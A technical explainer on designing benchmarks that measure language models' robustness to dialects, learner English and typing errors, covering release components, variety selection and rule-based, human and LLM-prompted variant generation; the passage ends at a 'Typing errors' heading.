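# Benchmarks for robustness to linguistic variation: how they are designed, and when a release should include code and evaluation tools

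## What a benchmark of linguistic variation contains

A benchmark of linguistic variation tests whether a language model still answers a question correctly when someone puts the same question in another dialect, in a learner's English, with typing errors or in other words. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, use a piece of school arithmetic that shows what this involves. John wants to go on a school trip that costs $300. The school will pay half and he already has $50, so he is $100 short. The question at the end of the problem exists in standard English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and a hurried typist might produce a third version:

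- Standard English: "How much money is John missing if he has $50 ..."
- AAVE: "How much money John be missin' if he got $50 ..."
- With typing errors: "How much moeny is John missimg if he has $50 ..."

A model is robust on this problem if it answers $100 all three times. A model that leaves out the school's share and answers $250 each time is consistent but wrong. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) therefore checks whether predictions are correct as well as stable across dialect forms.

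A benchmark is a standard test that different people can reuse to compare models. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, describes benchmarks as "shared comparison points" in the announcement of its 2026 evaluation track. A benchmark consists of items, each a question with an accepted answer that counts as right. The source item is the original question, usually in standard language, and a variant is a rewritten version that should keep the same accepted answer. A variety is a form of a language that some group uses. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a system for converting test questions out of standard American English, includes two kinds of variety: regional dialects, such as Irish English, and the English of learners who share a first language, such as Arabic.

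Four kinds of variation appear most often. Dialect changes grammar and vocabulary in ways that a community of speakers shares; one converted item in *Trans-EnV* begins "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank". Learner language reflects the writer's first language and proficiency, so it may lack plurals and prepositions ("Joe has twice many car"). Typing errors affect single words, and *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into replaced, inserted, deleted and transposed characters. Paraphrase uses different words or word order within standard language, as in the reworded question "How far short is he?"

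The basic score is the robustness gap:

robustness gap = accuracy on source items − accuracy on their variants

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, used four matched versions of each question: clean, learner-style, misspelled, and learner-style with misspellings. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 answered 96.8% of the clean questions correctly. Typing errors at three increasing rates lowered its accuracy by 1.3, 2.5 and 5.8 percentage points. Learner-style rewriting lowered it by 9.4 points when modelled on French speakers' English and by 25.1 points when modelled on Arabic speakers' English. Dialect had a smaller effect in tests by Lee and colleagues, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.1% on the original GSM8K to an average of 94.0% across 18 dialects.

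Liu and colleagues also compared a sample of their variants with the source items by hand. Averaged over six benchmarks, only 60.0% to 73.3% of the learner-style variants, depending on the first language, kept both the meaning and the information needed for the task. Some of the 25-point gap may therefore come from questions that nobody could have answered as intended, but readers cannot tell how much from the score alone.

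Tests of this kind came into language technology from software engineering. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool for behavioural testing, which examines only a program's inputs and outputs. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping two neighbouring letters in a tweet, and count how often the output changes. In three commercial programs for detecting sentiment, the swap caused failures in 5.6%, 10.2% and 10.4% of cases. Dialect versions of standard test suites followed. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used rules to rewrite seven language-understanding tasks into AAVE, and was succeeded by *Multi-VALUE* (2022), though *DiaLLM* (2026) still uses VALUE as a robustness test. With general-purpose language models, attention shifted from classifying sentences to solving problems. ReDial,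 which contains John's trip, covers programming, mathematics, logic and planning, while *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to translate existing tests into five English dialects. Similar benchmarks now exist for dialects of Arabic and Vietnamese.

### The parts of a release

At least seven things stand behind a published gap, and a team can release most of them without the others.

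| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source items | The original questions and their accepted answers | Measure the baseline; compare each variant with its original |
| Variants | The rewritten questions; a fixed, published set of them is a frozen corpus | Read them, judge whether the meaning survived, and test new models on the same texts |
| Generator | The program that turns source items into variants, by rules, by a prompted language model, or both | Convert other questions, make fresh variants of the old ones, and trace a faulty variant to the step that spoiled it |
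| Prompts | The full text that the model receives, including instructions and any worked examples | Put the question to another model in exactly the same way |
| Evaluation code, or harness | The software that builds the prompt, runs the model, extracts the answer and scores it | Run the whole test on another model; look for errors in scoring |
| Raw model outputs | Everything the model wrote in reply | Score the old replies again, even after the model has been withdrawn |
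| Documentation | An account of sources, writers, settings, versions and known faults | Decide which people, texts and models the result applies to |

*AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a benchmark as a combination of infrastructure, dataset, task or workflow, metrics, constraints, results and version. It also describes a rubric that a working group of the MLCommons consortium uses to rate new submissions on software environment, problem specification, dataset, metrics, reference solution and documentation. Neither list has a separate entry for a generator or for the link between a variant and its source item, although a robustness gap depends on that link. For example, Lee and colleagues dropped learner-English items whose vocabulary they could not simplify enough, including complex law questions, but their results compare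 both the dialects and learner English with the same accuracy figure for the originals. Calculating a gap over exactly matched items requires knowing which ones were dropped.

Prompts need their own row because two teams can use identical variants of John's problem and still run different tests. In ReDial, the AAVE speakers rewrote the instructions along with the problem, including the request to simplify the answer and put it between tags. Zhao and colleagues put typing errors in the problem but not in the instructions, to avoid altering the task itself. Both choices are defensible, but readers couldn't see the difference from a file of problems without the surrounding prompt.

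Raw outputs let readers resolve discrepancies between published numbers. In the main results of Lin and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 model scores 0.878 on mathematics and 0.947 on logic in standard English, but averaging the appendix's figures for each question set gives 0.947 for mathematics and 0.878 for logic. Two column headings were probably swapped, which doesn't change the overall gap but matters for knowing which kind of reasoning suffers more. Readers could check which scores are right by counting the correct answers in the raw outputs.

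When people write the variants, there is no generator to publish, and the nearest equivalent is the instructions the writers followed. Lin and colleagues publish theirs: writers could add or drop filler words but had to leave numbers, units, equations, proper nouns and function names unchanged. They also describe the writers. Eleven of the thirteen AAVE speakers gave details about themselves. All eleven were between 23 and 35 years old and had university degrees, and nine were men. These details help readers judge whether the result applies to AAVE speakers in general.

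Teams differ in what they release. Ziems and colleagues released their transformation code, the synthetic texts and a set of gold-standard texts from AAVE speakers. Lee and colleagues published code and finished datasets at separate addresses, and Zhao and colleagues released their typing-error generator, MulTypo, as a software package. Because these generators were public, Liu and colleagues could run questions through *Trans-EnV* and then through MulTypo to test the combined effect of learner English and typing errors. They could not have added typing errors to the learner-style questions if they had only had a fixed set of misspelled standard questions. Liu and colleagues offer their own variants, model outputs and audit records on request, and promise to release their code on publication.

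### Re-running, re-implementing and repeating

What an outsider needs from this list depends on the kind of check they have in mind.

Re-running means using a paper's code and data to check whether the same numbers come out. It catches a wrong file, a mislabelled column or a setting that differs from the paper's. It is poor at catching deeper faults, because a bad variant run through the same code again produces the same misleading score.

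Re-implementing means writing new software from the published description and applying it to the same source items. If the gap in scores remains, it probably does not depend on an unreported detail of the original program. The description has to be very complete. MulTypo, for instance, skips every word that contains a number, whether in digits or in letters. Someone who rebuilt it without that rule could change John's $300 to $390 and record a wrong answer unrelated to the model's tolerance for bad spelling.

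Repeating a study means running it again with new items or new speakers, such as other arithmetic problems and another group of AAVE writers. This shows whether a gap comes from the dialect or only from one collection of sentences. It requires little from the original study beyond a clear description of the method. Studies have already done this to some extent. Most models scored lower on dialect questions whether the questions were rewritten by people (ReDial), translated by a language model (*EnDive*) or converted feature by feature (*Trans-EnV*). The size of the drop is harder to compare because the models, tasks and rewriting methods differed between studies.

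The literature has no settled names for these activities, so the plain verbs are safer. The US National Academies' 2019 definitions, quoted in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), reserve "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code and "replicability" for studies that collect new data. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing, used the two words the other way round until it swapped them to match other sciences, as *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) recounts. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), Raff, Benaroch and colleagues group new code and new data under "replicability". *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a programme at the NeurIPS conference, separates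 them, but it calls a result that survives re-implementation on the same data "robust", which already has another meaning in this field.

Re-running requires nearly everything in the table. Re-implementing requires the source items and an exact specification, and the original variants help to show where two programs diverge. For repeating, good documentation may be enough. Releasing more of a benchmark also increases the risk to the test, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models and a public generator can be used to produce unlimited practice material. Whether to publish only the texts, include the code, or keep some parts private therefore depends on which check each part makes possible and how its release could compromise the test.

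## Choosing which kinds of variation to test

People could ask John's question about the school trip in thousands of ways, and no benchmark can include them all. Designers have to choose which varieties to test, and then which features of each variety to include in the variants. Both choices affect the score. When Lee and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on GSM8K, its accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points in the English of southeast England and by 4.7 points in Newfoundland English. A team that tested only one of these varieties would have drawn a different conclusion about the model than a team that tested only the other.

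### Dialects from an atlas

For English, the usual starting point is the electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a grammar database that linguists at Freiburg first released in 2011. *eWAVE 3.0* (Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret) calls it the largest available database of English varieties, with 77 in total. *New version of eWAVE The Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English* (Ehret, 2020) divides these into 51 varieties of English and 26 pidgins and creoles, contact languages that share much of their vocabulary with English. Informants received a questionnaire covering 235 grammatical features, such as "me" in place of "I" in "Sarah and me are going to the market". The atlas grades each feature in each variety as pervasive or obligatory, neither pervasive nor extremely rare, extremely rare, or absent. It has separate codes for features that cannot apply and for missing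 information.

Lee and colleagues scored these grades as 1 for pervasive, 0.5 for the middle grade, 0.25 for extremely rare and 0 for everything else, so each variety became a row of 235 numbers. They compressed the rows with singular value decomposition, which replaces many overlapping columns with a few while keeping most of the differences (here 90% of the variance). They then sorted the varieties into five clusters. To exclude pidgins and creoles, which they treat as separate languages, they kept only the clusters that contained well-known dialects such as AAVE and Welsh English. This left 18 dialects.

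The arithmetic doesn't make this selection neutral, because people decided which clusters to keep. The 18 varieties include the English of Tristan da Cunha, a South Atlantic island with a few hundred inhabitants, but none from Africa or Asia. The description also leaves the clustering method unclear. Lee and colleagues call it K-nearest neighbours clustering, but K-nearest neighbours normally assigns items to groups that already exist, and the checks they used to settle on five clusters usually accompany another method, k-means. To redo the selection with confidence, an outsider would need the clustering code, or at least a list of the varieties in each cluster.

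For each dialect, the team then used only the features with the highest grade. The choice of features matters because some cause more model errors than others. Ziems and colleagues measured the effect of single features in VALUE by testing RoBERTa, an older language model, on whether one sentence follows from another. Double negation ("He don't have no camera") turned 6.9% of its correct answers into wrong ones, while verbs without their usual endings ("She study linguistics") changed 2.9%.

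A single atlas entry may also be too broad. One of the 18 dialects is "English dialects in the North of England", which covers both Yorkshire and Tyneside, where Geordie is spoken. In *The Hrunting of AI*, Li and de Wynter (2026) asked native speakers to judge replies that models had written in the Yorkshire and Geordie dialects. Claude Opus 4.1 met all the quality criteria in 97.6% of its Yorkshire replies and 71.0% of its Geordie ones, and GPT-4.1 in 98.0% and 64.4%. These figures measure how well models write a dialect, and a model may understand more than it can write. The Geordie judges also agreed with one another less than the Yorkshire judges did (0.67 against 0.96, where 1 is full agreement), so some of the difference may come from the judging. Even so, one score for northern England could easily hide a difference between the two dialects.

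### Learner English from proficiency and first language

Earlier studies of how a first language shapes someone's English typically covered fewer than six grammatical elements per language, so Lee and colleagues built their own lists. For proficiency, they used the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), a standard scale whose six levels (A1 to C2) they merged into A (basic), B (intermediate) and C (proficient). They dropped C as too close to native English. The English Grammar Profile, a catalogue based on a large collection of learners' writing, assigns 1,222 grammatical abilities to CEFR levels, such as using adjective phrases to modify nouns (B2). To produce level A English, *Trans-EnV* removes the constructions that the catalogue assigns to B or C.

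To find first-language features, the team ran an automatic grammar checker over three collections of learners' essays. They grouped the errors into 42 categories and compared writers at the same proficiency level, to avoid mistaking a common beginner's error for an influence of Arabic or Japanese. They then used statistical tests to select about ten features for each first language at each level. For Japanese speakers, for instance, one feature was the use of continuous forms for verbs that describe states, as in "I am knowing". Ten first languages at two levels gave 20 learner varieties.

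A grammar checker finds only what it classifies as an error. If Arabic speakers tend to avoid a difficult construction or favour a particular word, the method misses it, so the resulting variety consists only of mistakes. The lists also overlap a good deal. Omitted prepositions appear on eight of the ten, so a drop in accuracy under the Arabic setting may have little to do with Arabic. The use of GPT-4o mini to label essays by proficiency is a minor concern, because nearly all the essays came from a collection that already had labels. The model labelled only the other two collections, and it was right just 77.3% of the time on a separate test.

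### What the lists leave out

eWAVE covers grammar only. Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, a framework for writing conversations in nine national varieties of English, point out that it omits spelling ("colour" for "color") and vocabulary ("flat" for "apartment"). They give the example of a British customer who asks a shopping assistant for red pants. The customer wants underwear, but a model that assumes American usage will order trousers. Substitutions of this kind can change the accepted answer to a question, so designers who add vocabulary also take on more checking.

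Pragmatics, the way people use context, politeness and hints to convey what they mean, is missing for another reason. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write the instructions for applying each feature and told it to avoid context, culture and metaphor because people might judge those differently. This makes the conversion more predictable, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model understands an indirect request.

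Another problem is that eWAVE describes spontaneous spoken English, while the benchmarks are written. Some of the AAVE speakers who worked on VALUE objected to "dey", a spelling for "there are" that Ziems and colleagues had taken from the linguistics literature, and suggested "dey're" instead. The benchmarks also don't test accent or pronunciation.

Speakers also choose which features to use, and how many, depending on who they are with and how they want to come across. VALUE modifies its sentences as much as its rules allow, and Ziems and colleagues warn that the resulting density of features "may appear exaggerated". Density can also be low. In the GSM8K questions of *Trans-EnV*, dialect conversion applied an average of 1.6 features per question and left about 36% unchanged, whereas learner conversion applied 2.6 and left about 5% unchanged. Unchanged questions can lower accuracy only by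 chance, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's average dialect gap of 2.1 points corresponds to roughly 3.3 points on the questions that did change. Part of the contrast between dialect and learner English in these results comes from how much of the text the generator altered.

For *DialectLLM*, Oh and colleagues had linguists and native speakers regrade the eWAVE features to better reflect real usage. The new grades matched eWAVE's for only 34% of features. A feature with the top grade always enters the pool of changes for a conversation, one with the next grade enters it 60% of the time, and a rare one 30% of the time. Other native speakers judged *DialectLLM*'s text more natural than *Trans-EnV*'s in 98.8% of pairs, but more natural variants would not necessarily produce a different robustness gap.

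### Questions and replies need different features

The same annotators marked whether a model should use each feature in its own replies. They rejected up to 90% of the features in eWAVE, depending on the dialect. For example, every annotator thought models should avoid the filler "like" ("He was, like, very angry"), even though it is common in speech.

Oh and colleagues then wrote two versions of the same replies, one with features that users might produce and one with only those that annotators had approved for models. Across six varieties, native speakers preferred the restricted version in about 81% of pairs and the fuller one in about 4%. The preference was almost unanimous for Irish English (99%) and weaker for Indian English (53%). A benchmark like ReDial, which rewrites the question and grades the answer, needs only a list of features that suit users. A benchmark that converts whole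 conversations, or that rewards a model for replying in dialect, also needs a list of features approved for models, and its documentation should specify which list applies to each message.

### Languages other than English

Benchmark designers cannot simply reuse a list of kinds of variation made for English in another language, because dialects differ from their standard languages in different ways. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2026) uses existing dialect tests in German, Italian and Arabic. In this data, German dialects differ from the standard largely in spelling; for example, "heute" (today) becomes "heinte" in South Tyrol. Italian dialects add more regional vocabulary, and Arabic dialects differ more broadly in words, word forms and spelling.

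Their training experiment suggests that these differences matter for test design, because random spelling errors seem to be a fair stand-in for German dialect but a poor one for Arabic. They trained Llama 2, an older open model, further on standard text, either clean or with random spelling errors, and then tested it on dialect. In German, accuracy at recognising what a user wants rose from 61.1% to 65.4% with clean text and to 71.2% with misspelled text. Misspelled text had no such advantage for finding names in Arabic dialects, where the score rose from 50.3 to 54.0 with clean text and to 52.7 with misspelled text. The gap between those two results is within the variation between training runs.

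Variety labels also need checking. Srivastava and Chiang report a warning from Laurie Burchell, a researcher at Common Crawl, that the Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni and Najdi texts in an Arabic topic-recognition test overlap substantially with Modern Standard Arabic. Leaving out those three varieties lowered average dialect accuracy by one to two points, so including them had made the models look more robust than they were.

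### Realistic samples and stress tests

A realistic sample contains each kind of variation as often as the intended users produce it, so a model's score estimates the performance those users will experience. A stress test includes more variation than usual to find where a model starts to fail. VALUE describes itself as a stress test.

Liu and colleagues set MulTypo, the typing-error generator, to rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. They describe 0.7 as a severe stress test and do not present it as everyday typing. The drops in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

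| Model | Accuracy on clean questions | Drop at 0.1 | Drop at 0.4 | Drop at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2% | 2.1 | 8.2 | 19.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.9% | 2.7 | 7.7 | 18.8 |

The four models look almost equally robust at the lowest rate, but at the highest the two small models lose about three times as much as the other two. A mild test would have missed this difference. But the results at 0.7 don't predict how often a real customer's typing will cause a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues don't state what share of words or letters each rate changes, so readers would need MulTypo's code or documentation even to judge where ordinary typing falls on the scale.

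### Two kinds of variation at once

Real messages often combine several kinds of variation. For example, people who write learner English also make typing errors. Liu and colleagues at Harvard tested whether results for each kind alone predict what happens when both occur. They ran each of four models on four matched versions of every question, from clean to learner-style with misspellings. The learner-style versions covered CEFR level A and eight first languages.

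Three of the six benchmarks had fixed answers: GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). The other three were open-ended. In MT-Bench a language model grades conversations, in AlpacaFarm a language model compares two replies, and in IFEval a program checks whether the reply followed explicit instructions.

For each combination of model, first language and typing-error rate, the team calculated an interaction score, where each drop is measured from the clean condition:

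interaction score = (learner-style drop + typing-error drop) − combined drop

A score of zero means that the two drops simply add up. A positive score means that the combination did less damage than the sum, and a negative score that it did more. GPT-5.2's results on GSM8K, with the Arabic setting and a typing-error rate of 0.7, show how this works:

- Clean questions: 96.8%
- Learner-style only: 71.7%, a drop of 25.1 points
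- Typing errors only: 91.0%, a drop of 5.8 points
- Both: 64.6%, a drop of 32.2 points

The separate drops add up to 30.9 points, slightly less than the 32.2-point drop from the combination, so the interaction score is 30.9 − 32.2 = −1.3 points. On the same versions of the questions, LLaMA-3-8B's interaction score was +1.5 points.

On GSM8K, adding the separate drops would have given a decent estimate of the combined drop. Liu and colleagues' table lists 96 differences between the combined drop and that sum, which range from −3.1 to +4.0 points and average about 0.1. The paper reports the same average but a standard deviation of 5.7 points, which is impossible for values in that range. Recalculating it from the table gives about 1.5, so the drops add up more closely than the reported figure implies.

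The guess fails elsewhere. LLaMA-3-8B had an average interaction score of +11.2 points on MMLU, meaning that the combination did far less damage than the sum. On AlpacaFarm, all four models had negative averages, meaning more damage than the sum, and on MT-Bench the sign differed between models. A positive score does not necessarily show that a model is robust. Random guessing gets about 25% right on a test with four options, so once typing errors have pushed a model close to that level, learner English has little accuracy left to remove. Liu and colleagues therefore use the interaction score only to describe the results, not to draw conclusions about how models process language. The score is also affected by some combined variants having lost the original meaning.

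Which kind of variation does more harm depends on the task. On GSM8K, learner-style rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score by an average of 19.6 points across the eight first languages, while typing errors at the highest rate lowered it by 5.8. On IFEval, typing errors did more harm, lowering the score by 25.5 points compared with 14.1 for learner-style rewriting, possibly because misspellings damaged keywords that the checking program looked for. Testing each kind separately on one benchmark therefore cannot establish how a model will handle both together on another. Designers have to test the combination or state that they did not.

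The same limit applies to every choice on the list, because a benchmark can show robustness only under the conditions it tests. In the Harvard results, GPT-5.2 answered 64.6% of GSM8K questions correctly after *Trans-EnV* had rewritten them in its level A Arabic setting and MulTypo had misspelled them at a rate of 0.7. These results do not establish how well GPT-5.2 serves Arabic speakers, since the experiment used no messages from them.

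## Producing the variants: people, rules and language models

Once designers have chosen their varieties and features, they need to produce the variants. Speakers of a dialect can rewrite questions by hand, a program can apply grammatical rules, or a language model can follow written instructions. These methods differ in cost and in the mistakes they introduce. They also leave behind different materials, which determine whether an outsider could reproduce the same texts.

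### Speakers of the dialect

*One Language, Many Gaps* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), another version of the paper on ReDial, describes how the team obtained 1,216 pairs of prompts in standard English and AAVE. The team drew the questions from seven existing test sets: 314 on programming, 362 on logic, 300 on mathematics and 240 on planning a series of steps. They edited some of the questions before anyone rewrote them in AAVE. For example, they gave every programming function the same name, to make models less likely to recognise a familiar problem, and corrected unclear task descriptions. The standard English half of ReDial therefore differs from the public originals, so anyone measuring the gap between the two dialects needs ReDial's own copy.

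The team hired thirteen self-described proficient AAVE speakers through data vendors. Those who rewrote programming questions had a background in computer science. Lin and colleagues set no language test, because AAVE varies from person to person and they did not want to impose a single form. They prohibited AI assistants and disabled copying and pasting. The writing box already contained the original question, which made editing it easier than asking a chatbot but may also have kept some rewrites close to the standard wording. According to this version of the paper, the team did not collect details such as age, but the other version gives ages for eleven of the writers.

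Each rewritten prompt then went through several checks:

1. Other AAVE speakers on the team read it and changed anything that sounded unnatural.
2. People who did not speak AAVE checked that the essential information was still there.
3. GPT-4o judged three times whether the new prompt was a valid paraphrase of the old one.
4. If all three judgements were negative, a person inspected the prompt again. No prompt failed on the model's word alone.
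5. Faulty prompts went back to the AAVE speakers, and the process continued until every prompt passed.

The team tested models between September and December 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 59.7% in standard English and 52.9% in AAVE. OpenAI's o1 fell from 89.2% to 86.6%, and GPT-4o from 83.2% to 71.6%. About four fifths of the correct answers GPT-4o lost overall were on the planning questions, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the prompt also asked it to reason step by step, its accuracy on the AAVE planning questions was 66.2%. GPT-4o's average gap therefore depends heavily on how many planning questions the benchmark contains and on the prompt used for them.

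Human rewriting seems to capture things that grammatical rules miss. Lin and colleagues applied the AAVE rules of *Multi-VALUE* to the standard prompts, gradually increasing the density of dialect features. Accuracy generally fell as density rose, but even at the highest density, four of the five models lost less accuracy than on the human versions. They attribute the difference partly to phrasing, such as "wrap it up" where the standard prompt has "encode the answer".

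But the writers also changed things that have nothing to do with dialect. In one programming prompt, the AAVE version adds an explanation of why an example returns "False", which could make the question easier. In John's school-trip problem, the instructions contain "tehn" for "then", which could make it harder. The human versions are probably closer to what AAVE speakers would type, but they make it harder to trace a wrong answer to a particular feature.

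The other limit is scale, because ReDial covers one dialect and extending it to another would mean recruiting new speakers and repeating every check. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not fully control how the vendor recruited people or ran the work.

### Grammatical rules

A rule-based generator begins with a parser, a program that labels the grammar of a sentence. The parser gives each word a part of speech, such as noun or past participle, and a dependency relation, which records the word's role in relation to another word, such as the subject or object of a verb. Each rule specifies a pattern of labels and an edit to make wherever that pattern occurs. VALUE has eleven grammatical rules for AAVE, including these:

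| Feature | Pattern in the standard sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted "be" | "is", "are" or another auxiliary verb, under certain conditions | "We are better than before" becomes "We better than before" |
| Double negation | A negated verb with an indefinite noun as its object | "He doesn't have a camera" becomes "He don't have no camera" |
| Omitted possessive | An ending that the parser labels as possessive | "Rolanda's bed" becomes "Rolanda bed" |

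*Multi-VALUE* extended the approach to 189 rules for 50 dialects, based on the eWAVE atlas. One of its rules produces a passive from Colloquial Singapore English that uses the verb "give". Applied to the sentence "The boy was scolded by his teacher", it would work as follows:

1. The parser labels "scolded" as the main verb and a past participle, "boy" as the subject of a passive verb, and "by his teacher" as the phrase that names who did the scolding.
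2. These are the labels that the rule requires, so the program starts a new sentence with the passive subject, "The boy".
3. It adds "give", followed by the person responsible, "his teacher".
4. It changes "scolded" to its base form and puts it at the end: "The boy give his teacher scold".

The result depends on correct labels. In "The boy was scolded by the gate", the gate is probably where the scolding happened. If the parser wrongly labelled the gate as the one doing the scolding, the program would write "The boy give the gate scold".

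This is also why changing the parser's version could change the variants even if the rules' code stayed the same. *Multi-VALUE* used version 2.1.0 of spaCy, a language-processing library, and version 5.5.2 of inflect, which helps to produce word forms. spaCy's parser is a trained statistical model, so a different version may label the same sentence differently and cause a different rule to apply, or none. Renaming a label could also disable a rule. The "give" rule requires a word labelled "nsubjpass", and some other labelling schemes write "nsubj:pass" for the same relation.

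Some rules also apply only part of the time. *Multi-VALUE* sets each feature's probability according to its eWAVE grade, using the same percentages as *DialectLLM* (100%, 60% and 30%). To reproduce the same sentences, an outsider needs the rules, the parser and the random seed, which is the number that fixes the program's random choices.

Grammatical rules leave most of the vocabulary alone, so Ziems and colleagues built a separate word list for VALUE from a collection of Twitter messages. They represented each word as a vector, a list of 200 numbers that reflects which words tend to appear near it. For a seed set S of known word pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) from the two varieties, they calculated the average difference:

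c = (1/|S|) × Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)

The vector c gives the typical direction from one variety to the other. The team then ranked other word pairs by how closely the difference between their vectors matched the direction of c, measured by cosine similarity. Automatic filtering left 2,460 pairs. The team removed 472 of these by hand because the meanings differed, leaving 1,988. Where a standard word had several counterparts, the program chose one at random.

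Words that appear in similar contexts can differ in meaning, and the manual filter missed some of these cases. The published sample of the list includes "def", usually short for "definitely", as a replacement for "probably". In MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, that change could alter the correct answer. Word replacement affected 69% of the MNLI items, far more than any grammatical rule.

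The AAVE speakers who validated VALUE's rules judged only the program's grammatical changes, not these replacements. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. By majority vote, they accepted between 91.4% and 97.9% of the edits, depending on the rule. They unanimously accepted only 57.9% of the edits that replaced "there is" with "it's" or "dey", and 85.3% of those that omitted a possessive. Many errors came from applying a rule too widely. For example, the possessive rule should not change a brand name such as "Reese's Pieces".

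For *Multi-VALUE*, 72 speakers of ten dialects judged about 19,000 sentence pairs. The published accuracy figures cover 92 of the 189 rules, and 74 of these 92 were right more than 95% of the time. Even accurate rules can produce a faulty sentence when several are applied to it. If each edit has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, a sentence with eight edits has a 66% chance of containing no error (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

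The team used its program to convert whole questions from CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, into Indian English and Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican American communities. Speakers accepted 82.7% of the Chicano English conversions and 66.1% of the Indian English ones, which contained more dialect features. The speakers then rephrased or removed the faulty edits, leaving 1,498 converted questions in Chicano English and 5,289 in Indian English.

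Rules take expert work to write but little computation to run. More cautious rules make fewer mistakes but also produce fewer usable sentences. Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025) wrote fourteen functions for *DaLA*, a test of whether models can recognise incorrect Danish. Each function inserts one common error. Where an edit might accidentally produce correct Danish, they preferred to leave the sentence out. Each remaining sentence receives one error, and the program starts with the error that fits the fewest sentences so that other errors don't use those sentences up. Adding source sentences can change this order, so an unchanged sentence may receive a different error.

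### Prompted language models

A language model can convert text without a separate program for every feature. The simplest method is to ask it for a dialect by name, but Lin and colleagues avoided this because the model that does the rewriting may share the biases that the benchmark is supposed to reveal. Lee and colleagues found another problem when they built *Trans-EnV*: models often failed to apply a feature when the prompt contained only its name. They therefore used written guidelines and a separate check after each edit:

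1. GPT-4 receives the name of a feature, a short description and some examples, and writes a guideline. Its first part, qualification, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether the feature fits a sentence. The second part, application, describes the edit. A specialist in second-language acquisition reviewed all the guidelines.
2. For learner English, a model first replaces advanced words with simpler ones. Up to 15% of the words may remain above the target level, because real learners also know some advanced words.
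3. The program puts the variety's features in random order.
4. Gemma 2 27B, a model from Google, answers the qualification questions for the first feature. If any answer is no, it leaves the sentence unchanged. Otherwise it makes the edit.
5. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, checks whether the new sentence keeps the essential information. If it does not, the program discards the edit.
6. The sentence goes on to the next feature, with any accepted edits still in place.

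Two of these rounds can be illustrated with a mathematics question that begins "There are 66 fish in the fish tank" and then gives the share of the fish that have red stripes. The first feature adds "-s" to irregular plurals. The sentence qualifies because "fish" can be a plural without an ending, so the model writes "There are 66 fishs in the fish tank" and makes the same change in the next sentence. It leaves "fish tank" alone because "fish" is not plural there. The edit keeps the numbers and the stripes, so it can pass the meaning check. The second feature uses "there's" with plural nouns. The sentence qualifies because "fishs" is plural, and it becomes "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank".

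Applying these two features in the opposite order would produce the same text, but the order matters for other combinations. For instance, once "There are" has become "There's", a feature that deletes "are" can no longer apply. Randomizing the order prevents one feature from always blocking another, but anyone who wants to reproduce an exact variant needs to know the order used for that item.

A model following the guidelines can misapply a feature. Some dialects extend the "-s" of "he runs" to every person in the present tense. In an example from the team's own evaluation, *Trans-EnV* applied this feature to "A company may become insolvent if it" and produced "A company may becomes insolvent if it". The model had accepted "become" as a present-tense verb, but after "may" it is an infinitive, so the feature should not apply. The evaluators, three graduate students trained in English grammar,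 judged whether the edit followed the guideline and preserved the meaning, but not whether a speaker of the dialect would use the sentence. A variant could therefore satisfy both criteria without belonging to any real dialect.

The meaning check also deliberately lets some errors through. Its prompt tells the model to ignore grammar and missing prepositions, because otherwise it would reject much ordinary learner English. In another example, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" became "Joe has twice many car Robert". Both instances of "as", which made the comparison clear, were lost, apparently because the model treated them as prepositions.

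The number of valid variants depends heavily on the rewriting model. With the same guidelines, Gemma 2 27B produced 23 valid outputs out of 25, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B produced only 14. A team that reused the guidelines with a cheaper model could create a much worse benchmark under the same name.

*Trans-EnV* contains about 952,000 items, nearly 800 times the number of pairs in ReDial. The published running times for its six source datasets total about 29 hours on two graphics processors, ranging from 1 hour 50 minutes for TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, to 11 hours for MMLU. Lee and colleagues do not make clear whether these times cover one variety or all 38. If they cover one, the full conversion would take more than six weeks on the same hardware. That would still require far less human labour than rewriting the questions by hand, but many small teams would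 be unable to repeat it exactly.

### Typing errors

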